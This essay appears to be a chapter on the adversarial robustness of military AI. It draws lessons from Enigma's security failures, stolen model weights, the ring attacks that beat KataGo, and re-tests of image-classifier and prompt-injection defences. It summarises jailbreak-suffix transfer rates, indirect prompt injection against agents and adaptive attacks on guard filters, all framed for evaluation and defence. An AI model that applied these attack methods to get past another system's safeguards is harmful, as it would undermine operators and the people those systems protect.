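German experts had studied Enigma's security since the 1920s. According to Meyer, they worked out that an enemy would need about 30 messages enciphered from the same starting position, and that the plugboard would withstand every attack they knew of.

They did this without seeing how the army used the machine. Fricke, a German cryptologist whom Weierud and Zabell quote, told his interrogators in 1945 that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack their own side's messages as if they were foreign, but had never had the chance. They could not see clerks choosing aaa or commands sending the same message word for word in several keys. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, lists this repetition among the weaknesses the British exploited. Codebreakers who had read the message in one key could use it as a *crib*, a piece of known or guessed text,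 to break the others.

The German army had no unit devoted solely to the security of its communications until 1939. In 1942 its experts warned that all its hand ciphers, which clerks worked with pencil and paper, were solvable. The staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far with them. An army would be making the same mistake if it took its drone's 300 clean flights as proof that an enemy had no secret roof pattern that could fool the drone.

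The strongest warning came in 1939, when German troops in Poland captured deciphered copies of German messages. Investigators noticed that two mathematics students had been receiving exceptionally large salaries. The investigators studied Enigma again and correctly identified the double encipherment of the starting position as a weakness. But they doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because doing so would have required either a special machine or lengthy work on punched-card equipment.

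The Poles had built such machines. They followed the cyclometer with the *bombes*, which linked copies of Enigma's drums to test possible solutions far faster than a person could. In 1940 the Germans changed the way clerks sent the starting position and raised the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten. (Meyer says the early machine had only three pairs, but Rejewski, who had the key tables, says six.) The Poles had passed their methods to the British, who built their own bombes that worked from cribs. The British read the main air force key almost continuously from 1940 until the end of the war.

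### How they explained the losses

In early August 1943, Allied forces appeared at every rendezvous that German submarines had arranged at sea. That month, a German agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading the submarines' orders. The German navy left the matter unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason.

It had explained earlier losses similarly. After the British found and sank the battleship *Bismarck*, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007). When Allied convoys steered around waiting submarines, the Germans credited British detection devices. Ratcliff's article *Search for Security* examines several surviving navy investigations and concludes that the investigators used flawed methods and dismissed fairly obvious signs. Thimbleby suggests confirmation bias as an explanation,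 since people who already believed that Enigma was secure would tend to select evidence that it was.

The Allies also worked to make the wrong explanations convincing. Commanders could act on an Enigma message only if they had a second source as a cover story, such as a prisoner's interrogation. Before attacking a submarine they had found through Enigma, they usually sent an aircraft to "discover" it. The Germans investigating these losses were therefore relying partly on evidence the Allies had arranged.

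German organisations also kept evidence from one another. An army officer named Kempe refused to show the captured Polish documents to Wilhelm Fenner, who ran codebreaking for the armed forces' high command, because the two men were on bad terms. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish success, and the high command never heard about the agent in Washington. In 1943 or 1944, two captured Polish officers confirmed that their country had read Enigma before the war. The interrogator did not bother to ask how, and the Germans decided that the problem was an old one.

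Ratcliff and Meyer disagree about how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff says their investigations repeatedly confirmed Enigma's security, and former officers still believed in it decades later. Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew the Allies were reading it, because they kept important orders off the radio and spread their messages over more and more keys. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because Meyer also thinks the Germans suspected traitors of selling the daily keys, and spreading messages over many keys is a sensible response to that. Using more keys made the Allies' work harder but didn't fix the machine's basic weaknesses.

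### Which mistakes were avoidable

In July 1944 the German navy, worried about its submarine losses, told Hans-Joachim Frowein, a lieutenant with no experience of Enigma, to study the machine. His staff of twelve soon shrank to two people of any ability. By January 1945 he had found a way to break it that needed a crib of 25 letters according to Weierud and Zabell, or 50 according to Meyer. So the Germans were well able to find the weakness, and a similar assignment in 1938 might have produced the same answer.

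Other errors were just as avoidable. The reviewers could have studied real messages and pooled their evidence. Britain and America set up specialist teams to attack their own side's ciphers. The Germans also had fixes they did not use. A ring with adjustable notches, which would have made the drums turn less predictably, was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. After the war, the German mathematician Otto Buggisch listed five weaknesses in the army's machine. American assessors judged that correcting any one of them could easily have kept the Allies from breaking the cipher.

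Even better reviewers would for years have had little way of knowing what the enemy already held. In captured French files, the Germans found that someone working for their high command had sold keys to a different cipher around 1931 to 1933. That sounds like Schmidt, whom the Germans did not arrest until 1943. The reviewers also could not easily have imagined the scale of the attack. By 1945 the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park had attacked more than 200 networks of Enigma keys. Ratcliff points out that in the 1930s even a primitive computer seemed impossible in practice. A reviewer in 1943 had less excuse than one in 1930, because by then a prisoner in North Africa had described a large British and American installation of punched-card machines and nobody had followed it up.

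The Allies' silence after the war also misled the Germans. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's codebreaking service, wrote that the Allies would never have kept quiet about a triumph like breaking Enigma, but the British government kept the secret until 1974.

### What a stolen model gives an attacker

The Poles needed Schmidt's documents and Rejewski's mathematics to reconstruct the Enigma machine. A thief can skip that kind of reconstruction by copying the weights of the surveillance drone's model, which are the numbers set in training. Anyone with the weights and the surrounding software can run an exact duplicate.

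The duplicate gives white-box access, so the attacker can calculate which changes to the lorry's roof would most reduce the drone's chance of finding it. The attacker can also run as many trials as their computers allow, without the owner seeing them. When a model runs only on its owner's computers, the owner can log requests and cut off a suspicious user. Suppose a flaw takes ten million trials to find. The search would take 27 years at 1,000 requests a day to the owner's computers, but one day if the attacker's own machines ran ten million trials a day.

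An enemy with a copy of the army's actual software can also test thousands of patterns against it and keep only the most reliable. It would still be unsure whether those patterns would work outdoors or after later updates, but much of the uncertainty that discourages a surprise attack would be gone.

Stealing a model's weights only puts the enemy on equal terms with the army, provided that the army uses its own access to them. If a contractor owns the model and gives the army only the finished product, an enemy with the stolen weights may understand the drone better than the army's testers do.

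Attackers without the weights can use a substitute, either a public model or one they have trained to imitate the target. They calculate an attack on the substitute and hope it also works on the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues measured how often this succeeds in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They looked for strings of characters that would make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to it. With white-box access to an open model called Vicuna, they succeeded with 99 of 100 requests. They then tried strings calculated on open models against commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. The strings worked more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5, 66% against PaLM 2 and about 2% against Claude 2.

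These figures do not isolate the effect of access, because each percentage comes from a different model and some models resist such attacks better than others. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The attacks may have transferred so well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. A substitute is more useful the more closely it resembles the target, and a poor one can mislead, as the commercial Enigma misled Rejewski.

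Attackers can also sometimes recover part of the design from the outside. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues sent ordinary queries to two small OpenAI models and used linear algebra to reconstruct the final layer of each for under $20. Rejewski used intercepted messages in much the same way. But one layer is only a small part of a model, and nobody has publicly shown that the same method can recover a whole large one.

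### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the standard public work on the theft of weights. It describes 38 distinct ways to steal them, from breaking into computers to bribing employees, as the French did with Schmidt. It also sets out five levels of security, meant to stop increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs to the most capable states in their most important operations. Reaching the highest level would take much more investment over several years.

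AI companies have since published some of their security measures. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It designed them mainly to stop attackers such as criminal groups, and put states that specifically target the company out of scope. For a weapon, those states are the attackers that matter most. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's own account of how well the controls work.

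Even strong protection of a model's weights does not prevent others from imitating the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as training data for their own. If Anthropic's figures are right, an attacker can gather that much material for a substitute without access to the weights.

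Most of this advice concerns models in guarded data centres. A drone that has to recognise vehicles when it has no radio link must carry its model on board, and an enemy may shoot the drone down. Engineers can encrypt the weights and design chips that erase them when someone opens the case. These measures delay the enemy, but an army planning for a long war should probably assume that the enemy will eventually recover a copy.

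### Withholding the test results

Test reports can also help an attacker, because they describe where a weapon performs badly. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on major weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Only people with a military access card can now read the reports, which are on a secure network.

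The argument has some merit. The Germans put a genuine message in an instruction manual, and it helped Rejewski confirm the wiring he had worked out. AI makes it easier to search thousands of pages for such details. But the department gave no example of an adversary doing so with these reports. They had also been public for years, so any state that wanted them has had time to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), an American watchdog group, found that on 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's website and only the links had gone. It then published its own copies. Withdrawing the old reports therefore protects very little, though withholding future ones could protect more.

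Critics mainly worry about losing outside scrutiny. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued in a letter to the defence secretary that public reports help make sure the Pentagon fixes critical deficiencies before they hurt or kill service members (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). POGO also argues that the withdrawal appears to break the law, because one statute requires an annual report that is unclassified and free of distribution controls, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. The Pentagon briefly removed the reports after the September 2001 attacks, but it still gave printed copies to news organisations. This time, most outside readers will lose access, and the testing office has already lost most of its staff.

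Enigma gives some support to both sides. Schmidt's documents did great harm, but so did the German habit of keeping evidence from people who could have used it. Enigma is a better guide to secrecy inside a government than to secrecy from the public, since nobody would suggest that Germany should have published its cipher reviews. A compromise would be to withhold the details of a flaw but publish that it exists and whether anyone has fixed it.

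### How a weapon differs from a cipher

Enigma's designers expected an enemy to capture the machine, so they relied on a key that clerks changed every day. The drone's model has no equivalent, which makes its theft worse in this respect than the theft of a cipher machine. An army that learns of the theft can retrain the model, but retraining takes far longer than changing a key and may not defeat every old pattern.

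In other respects the defender of an AI weapon is better off than the Germans were. German forces broadcast Enigma messages every day, which gave the Poles a steady supply of material years before the war, whereas a drone kept in a hangar gives an enemy nothing to study. The Poles also knew at once when they had succeeded, because the decrypted messages were in readable German. An enemy who has calculated a roof pattern without the army's model has no such confirmation that it will work.

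An exploit against a weapon is also harder to keep using in secret. Reading a message leaves no trace on it, so the Allies could read Enigma messages for years while hiding the source of what they learned, and Germany suffered losses as a result until 1945. Operators are likely to notice a roof pattern once the enemy uses it, so an army may lose only one battle to it.

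## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a targeted search

Few outsiders can test a military AI system, but anyone can download KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go. Like an autonomous weapon, KataGo acts on its own against an opponent who wants it to lose. It has a far longer record than an army could collect for a new weapon. Since 2022, researchers have attacked it, then attacked it again after its developer repaired it, publishing the win rates and the resources used each time.

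### KataGo's record

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. The program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, about 57 million times by 2022. For any position, its neural network outputs a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program also searches ahead, trying sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate where they lead. Go programmers measure this search in *visits*, each of which adds roughly one position to those examined.

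According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and with more than about 128 visits it plays better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates its rating at about 5,120 with 4,096 visits, compared with 3,877 for the highest-rated human on record. A player rated D points below an opponent on this scale should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of their games, so that human should beat KataGo at 4,096 visits about once in 1,300 games.

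If an army tested KataGo as it tested the drone, with 300 games against players of that standard, KataGo would have about an 80% chance of winning them all. If it did, the army could correctly report, at 95% confidence, a loss rate below 1% against such players. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

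### How the attacking program learned

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. In a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers allowed themselves *gray-box access*, meaning that they could run KataGo's network on any position and read the results, but did not use its weights.

The attacker started with random weights, because one that started as a copy of KataGo might simply have become a better Go player. Its network was small and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When a normal Go program searches ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies as if the opponent would choose the same moves it would. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

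An attacker that loses every game learns very little, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the latest version, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first successful attacker lured KataGo, playing without search, into passing while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game. But passing is the best move in some positions, and there the patched program had to make a harmful move instead. Another attacker learned to set up those positions.

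Wang and colleagues then repeated the search against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. This attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train (days of computing on one V100, a data-centre chip), about 14% of their estimate for KataGo, and played less than 2% as many games. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo took more computing to train, and put the share at 10%. The table gives this attacker's results against the unpatched KataGo.

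| KataGo's search for each move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 visits | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from fifty games, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games at a setting that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

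The same attacker played badly against people. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it, and so did other amateurs. The researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was at some disadvantage there because it planned its moves as if every opponent were KataGo, though the researchers doubted this made much difference.

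### A ring of stones

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The opponent removes a whole group, however large, by filling the last empty point that touches it.

The attacker places a small group of stones as bait. KataGo surrounds the bait with a closed ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo can still save the ring by capturing the bait, which has few empty points left and cannot escape. An amateur would see this at once, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it. The loss is usually large enough to decide the game.

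KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

Searching further ahead helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win each one. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But later training against heavier search taught the attacker to set traps that took longer to close. Against an older attacker, KataGo's last chance came about six moves before the capture on average. Against the fully trained attacker, with KataGo using ten million visits, it came about eight moves before. In five other positions, from games lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

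### The same weakness in other programs

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People had much more success with the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and played the strategy without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage that a professional would expect to beat anyone. Other players have used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, and the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy.

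Finding the weakness took a great deal of computing, but using it afterwards took only a good player who knew about it. However, these programs all use similar networks and probably similar training, and the one that Pelrine beat 14 times was a customised KataGo. The results support the worry that an enemy could develop an exploit on a similar system, but they don't show how well it would work on a very different one.

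### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix this by training the program on more rings. From December 2022 he started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against the new KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though it built them slightly differently.

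Tseng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, repeated the exercise on the network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this special training. One of their attackers won 65% of its games with another version of the ring. A second attacker used a new method, setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then could not take back the stone that had captured them, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survived. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but far fewer when it searched more.

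Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all its games. Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of its games.

They also tried their own defence. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo reliably beat the attackers from the first eight rounds. But the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also weakened KataGo somewhat in ordinary play, since the undefended program beat the final version in 66% of their games.

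The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo and its relatives use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might evaluate a group's safety from local patterns and so make mistakes on large rings. A *vision transformer* can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program around one. It reached ninth place on the public server and won two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted to the new program won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits, so convolutional networks cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may learn a faulty way of evaluating groups that its training never exposes. They have not tested this directly.

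The table lists the new attackers. Its last column includes the cost of any earlier attacker from which the new one started.

| Defence | KataGo's visits | Attack | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| The same, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
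| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, ninth attacker | 65,536 | Ring | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | 512 | Ring | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because the researchers trained that program for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the old attacker to it took 409.

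An enemy that keeps its old attackers needs computing only for the extra training. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 new GPU-days, 0.7% of what that network had taken to train. But *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that finding a new attack took more computing against the defended versions of KataGo than against an undefended one.

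Repairing the defender against known attacks took much less compute than finding them. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days training the defender and 5,114 training the attackers. Wu could also repair KataGo quickly because the researchers told him what they had found. An enemy would not disclose its exploits, so an army would have to do the compute-intensive search itself before it could repair its system.

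### Strength on average and at worst

An agent's *average-case performance* is how well it does across the opponents and situations it usually meets. Its *worst-case performance* is how well it does against whichever opponent is best at beating it. KataGo's rating measures its average-case performance. No set of single-number ratings can describe the results here, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

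Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer program throughout its training. They found that it became vulnerable to the ring attack early on and showed no sign of becoming less so as its play improved.

A tester who runs the same kind of search can at best put an upper limit on how hard a program is to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring that difficulty by the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Wang and colleagues showed that 14% of the computing used to train KataGo was enough, so the minimum is no higher than that, but a better method might need 1%. A failed attack sets no lower limit, because it shows only that one method failed with a given amount of computing.

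The ninth attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits against the program with nine rounds of repair. Two fresh attackers won only 4% and 5% at the same setting, and both had stopped improving. A red team with only the fresh attackers' results would have had good reason to call the program secure at that setting. Testers would also find it hard to know when to stop searching. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with heavy search.

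The repairs also show how hard it is to count an AI model's flaws. Human players see all the ring attacks as the same trick, and once they learn to stop one, they can stop the rest. KataGo learned to stop particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. If its developer had recorded the ring as one flaw and marked it fixed in May 2023, that record would have been wrong at least three times in the following year.

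Making the task smaller did help, as the attackers never won with the ring or the gift on boards of 8 by 8 or smaller. Wu believes that KataGo plays close to perfectly on boards that small. This is weak evidence because the attackers had trained very little on small boards, but it fits Anderson's advice to keep the critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly.

### Evidence from other games

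Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit. They suggest that programs might do better if trained against a varied group of opponents, or with methods from poker that aim for a strategy no opponent can exploit. At about the same time, another team attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the Go and chess program on which KataGo's training is based. The attack won 90% of Go games when the copy did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

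Research since then has mostly extended the point to other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for a card game, some of which were almost equal when they played each other. Their results differed by 28 points against an opponent trained specifically to beat them, although the experiment had only one run for each defence. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) concerns an attacker that removes a player's options in small games, mostly versions of poker. Choosing which options to remove worked 2.2 times as well as removing them at random in a game with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as well in one with 5,531. This suggests that choosing the target matters more in more complicated games, although few real enemies can remove an opponent's legal moves.

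Searching for weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which an agent fails. It doesn't require training an attacker first, and it can work on many kinds of agent. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still counts KataGo among the best open programs and lists vulnerability to these attacks among the known imperfections of programs trained in this way.

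### How far the results apply to weapons

The attacker played about a million games against KataGo, and an enemy cannot fly a million missions against a drone kept in its hangar. With a stolen copy of the software and a good simulator, it could run nearly as many trials, provided the software didn't change in the meantime. The ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December network was almost useless against the one released in May. The Go results are therefore a poor guide to what an enemy could do if it knew little about the system, though this objection is much weaker if the enemy has stolen the model.

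The army can also search for exploits by playing against its own system as often as it likes. KataGo's developers could have done everything that Wang and colleagues did, and a search using 14% of the original training compute is feasible for a major weapon. The difficulty is in securing the system after the first attack is found, since nine rounds of finding attacks and repairing the weaknesses were not enough to secure KataGo.

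War also differs from Go because it involves sensors, teammates and confusion. Some of this makes an attacker's task harder. In Go both players see the whole board and every move has exactly the intended effect. A ring can take more than a hundred moves to build and capture, and on a battlefield smoke, delay or a passing vehicle might spoil such a slow trap. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easy to defend, since the attacker can make only legal moves and the defender is far better than any human. Sensors would give an enemy more ways to interfere, such as the painted roof. Teammates help if they fail in different ways, but several Go programs from separate developers failed in the same way.

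A human supervisor might also stop these attacks. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could do so almost every time, but their definition has someone who knows everything about the game choose that moment. A real supervisor would have no such help, and KataGo's estimate would show a 99% chance of winning until it was too late. An alarm triggered by uncertainty in the program's estimate would usually have come after the last chance to save the ring. The supervisor would therefore need to watch the game and judge the position independently, which is possible in Go but much harder for someone overseeing dozens of drones.

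## AI defences that passed their designers' tests

KataGo is only one program, and its failures may be partly due to peculiarities of Go. Defences for image classifiers and language models provide broader evidence. Designers publish a defence with their own test results, and other researchers then attack it and publish what they find. Comparing the two sets of results gives an idea of how far an army could trust a contractor's report that its system resists attack.

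A *static test* uses a set of attacks chosen beforehand. An *adaptive attack* is designed for the particular system or defence under test. An enemy with time and a copy of the army's software would use adaptive attacks.

### Twenty-two defences, tested again

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The nine were all the accepted defences whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with white-box access, except those that came with a mathematical proof. The researchers kept to the designers' limits on the attacker, who in most cases could change each colour value in an image by up to about 3% of its range, which a person would hardly notice. They got past six defences completely and one partly, and the claims for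 the other two held.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did the same with thirteen newer defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Almost no designers used adaptive attacks in their tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers still found a way past all thirteen, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

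The table gives some of the figures. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter them.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, designers' test | Accuracy under attack, re-test | Year of re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding each colour value, plus training on attacks | 80% | 30% | 2018 |
| Cleaning the image before classifying it | 46% | 9% | 2018 |
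| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% | 2018 |
| Replacing a standard part of the network with an erratic one | 50.0% | 0.16% | 2020 |
| Combining networks through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | 2020 |
| Combining networks trained to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% | 2020 |
| Blending the image with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | 2020 |
| Adding a separate detector for each class of object | 55% | 37% | 2020 |

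The rows are not comparable because the images and the limits on the attacker differ. Even where accuracy fell less, the defence may have added little. The network in the blending row scored 42.5% without blending, so the defence added about one percentage point of accuracy, compared with the gain of about fifteen that its designers had reported.

Altogether, 20 of the 22 defences did worse than their designers had claimed. This proportion can't be taken as the failure rate for AI defences in general, because Tramèr's team chose its thirteen to illustrate a range of ideas, though it reported on every one it chose. The re-testers were also among the most experienced people in the field, and they had the designers' code for most of the defences, which an enemy may not have.

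### Why the designers' figures were too high

Seven of the nine defences from 2018 disrupted the calculation that attackers use to choose how to alter each pixel, but did not remove the errors that the calculation was meant to find. Attacks that relied on this calculation therefore failed, and designers who tested only with those attacks got a high score whether or not the network could still be fooled.

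Tramèr and colleagues state the general problem as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A contractor could add a filter to the drone that recognises only one known roof pattern. The drone would pass 300 trials against that pattern and fail against a slightly different one. The test score therefore depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the defence.

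By 2020 the designers' mistakes were less obvious. Many tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, but did not adjust the attack to fit their own. The designers of the networks trained to differ stopped each search for errors while it was still finding new ones, so their 48.4% depended partly on how long they had searched. The separate detectors were more worrying, because the re-testers thought the designers seemed to have "done everything right" and expected the defence to hold, but its accuracy still fell from 55% to 37%.

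The way designers work also inflates the published figures. A designer who breaks a new defence will normally repair it and test it again, and publish only when the attacks stop working. By then, those attacks have helped shape the defence, so surviving them is weak evidence that it will withstand the next attacker. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which engineers keep separate from the training data. By that standard, someone should devise the attack after the design is finished, and any later change to the design requires a new attack, as KataGo's repairs also showed.

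Testers can check their attacks by including a case in which the defence has to fail. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a different one, so any classifier should fail. In its designers' tests, the error-correcting defence kept almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could move every colour value by half its range. That is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square, and with ten classes, a network given only grey squares should score about 10%. The attack was therefore faulty, but the designers had presented the same results as evidence that the defence was sound. In the drone trial, testers could hide the lorry completely, and they should suspect the trial if the drone still reports it.

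### Instructions hidden in data

Language models that act for a user, called *agents*, have a similar weakness. An agent may read emails, web pages and files during a task. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts an instruction in one of these, such as an order to send money, hoping the agent will follow it. An intelligence assistant that reads captured documents would face the same threat, because the enemy can write the documents.

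In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences for language models. Most of the designers had reported almost no successful attacks, but the researchers' attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Two studies from 2026 measured the gap between static and adaptive tests of defences against prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. For each defence, it compared the success rate of the best static attack with that of the best of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the average was 11.5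 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Some of the defences that looked strongest against static attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones.

Those averages come from different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks needed too many resources for that and ran on only 40. The researchers chose those 40 from cases in which at least one static attack had succeeded against the undefended model. That selection alone could produce a large gap. If only half of the 420 cases were vulnerable to any static attack, an overall success rate of 21.7% would be about 43% among the vulnerable cases, without any adaptation. The study is good evidence that the defences can fail badly, but it does not show how much of the 20-point rise came from adapting the attack. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would help separate the effect of adaptation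 from that of case selection.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using one fixed attack and one automated adaptive attack. The largest change was for PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognise injected instructions. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against it rose from 0.0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% for ProtectAI, two other filters. Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, who co-wrote *AutoDojo*, had also helped to design PIGuard, so a defence's designers can evidently find its weaknesses if they use a new attack.

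The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one in several cases, mostly against defences that were already weak. Ma and colleagues required every new injection to differ from the search's starting injections, even where one of those worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked best, so the higher of the two success rates is the one that matters to a defender.

The results also depend heavily on the model being defended. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the adaptive attack raised the success rate against PIGuard only from 0.0% to 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so any defence tested that way would have looked almost perfect. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the 28% measured on it is a poor guide to how often newer models would fail.

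Testers can therefore credit a defence with resistance that comes from the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested a guard program that screens requests before a model sees them, and counted the harmful requests the guard blocked separately from those the model refused on its own. The guard accounted for 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99% of the refusals, depending on what text it was given. It reached 99% only when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind a disguised one, which no guard in service would receive. An army could make a similar mistake with the drone if operators often spot the lorry in the video themselves and a trial of the whole system counts those sightings as the software's.

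The measured success rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, such as changing an address to one given in the request, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. An injected instruction is hard to tell from a legitimate one when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a file. The 28.0% is an average over one mixture of tasks, and a unit that delegated more freely would face a higher rate from the same attack.

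### What has held up

The two defences from 2018 whose claims survived both used *adversarial training*, in which engineers attack the network while training it and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. The stronger one was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 47% of them correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by about 3%. An ordinary network classifies about 95% correctly when nobody attacks it and almost none when somebody does.

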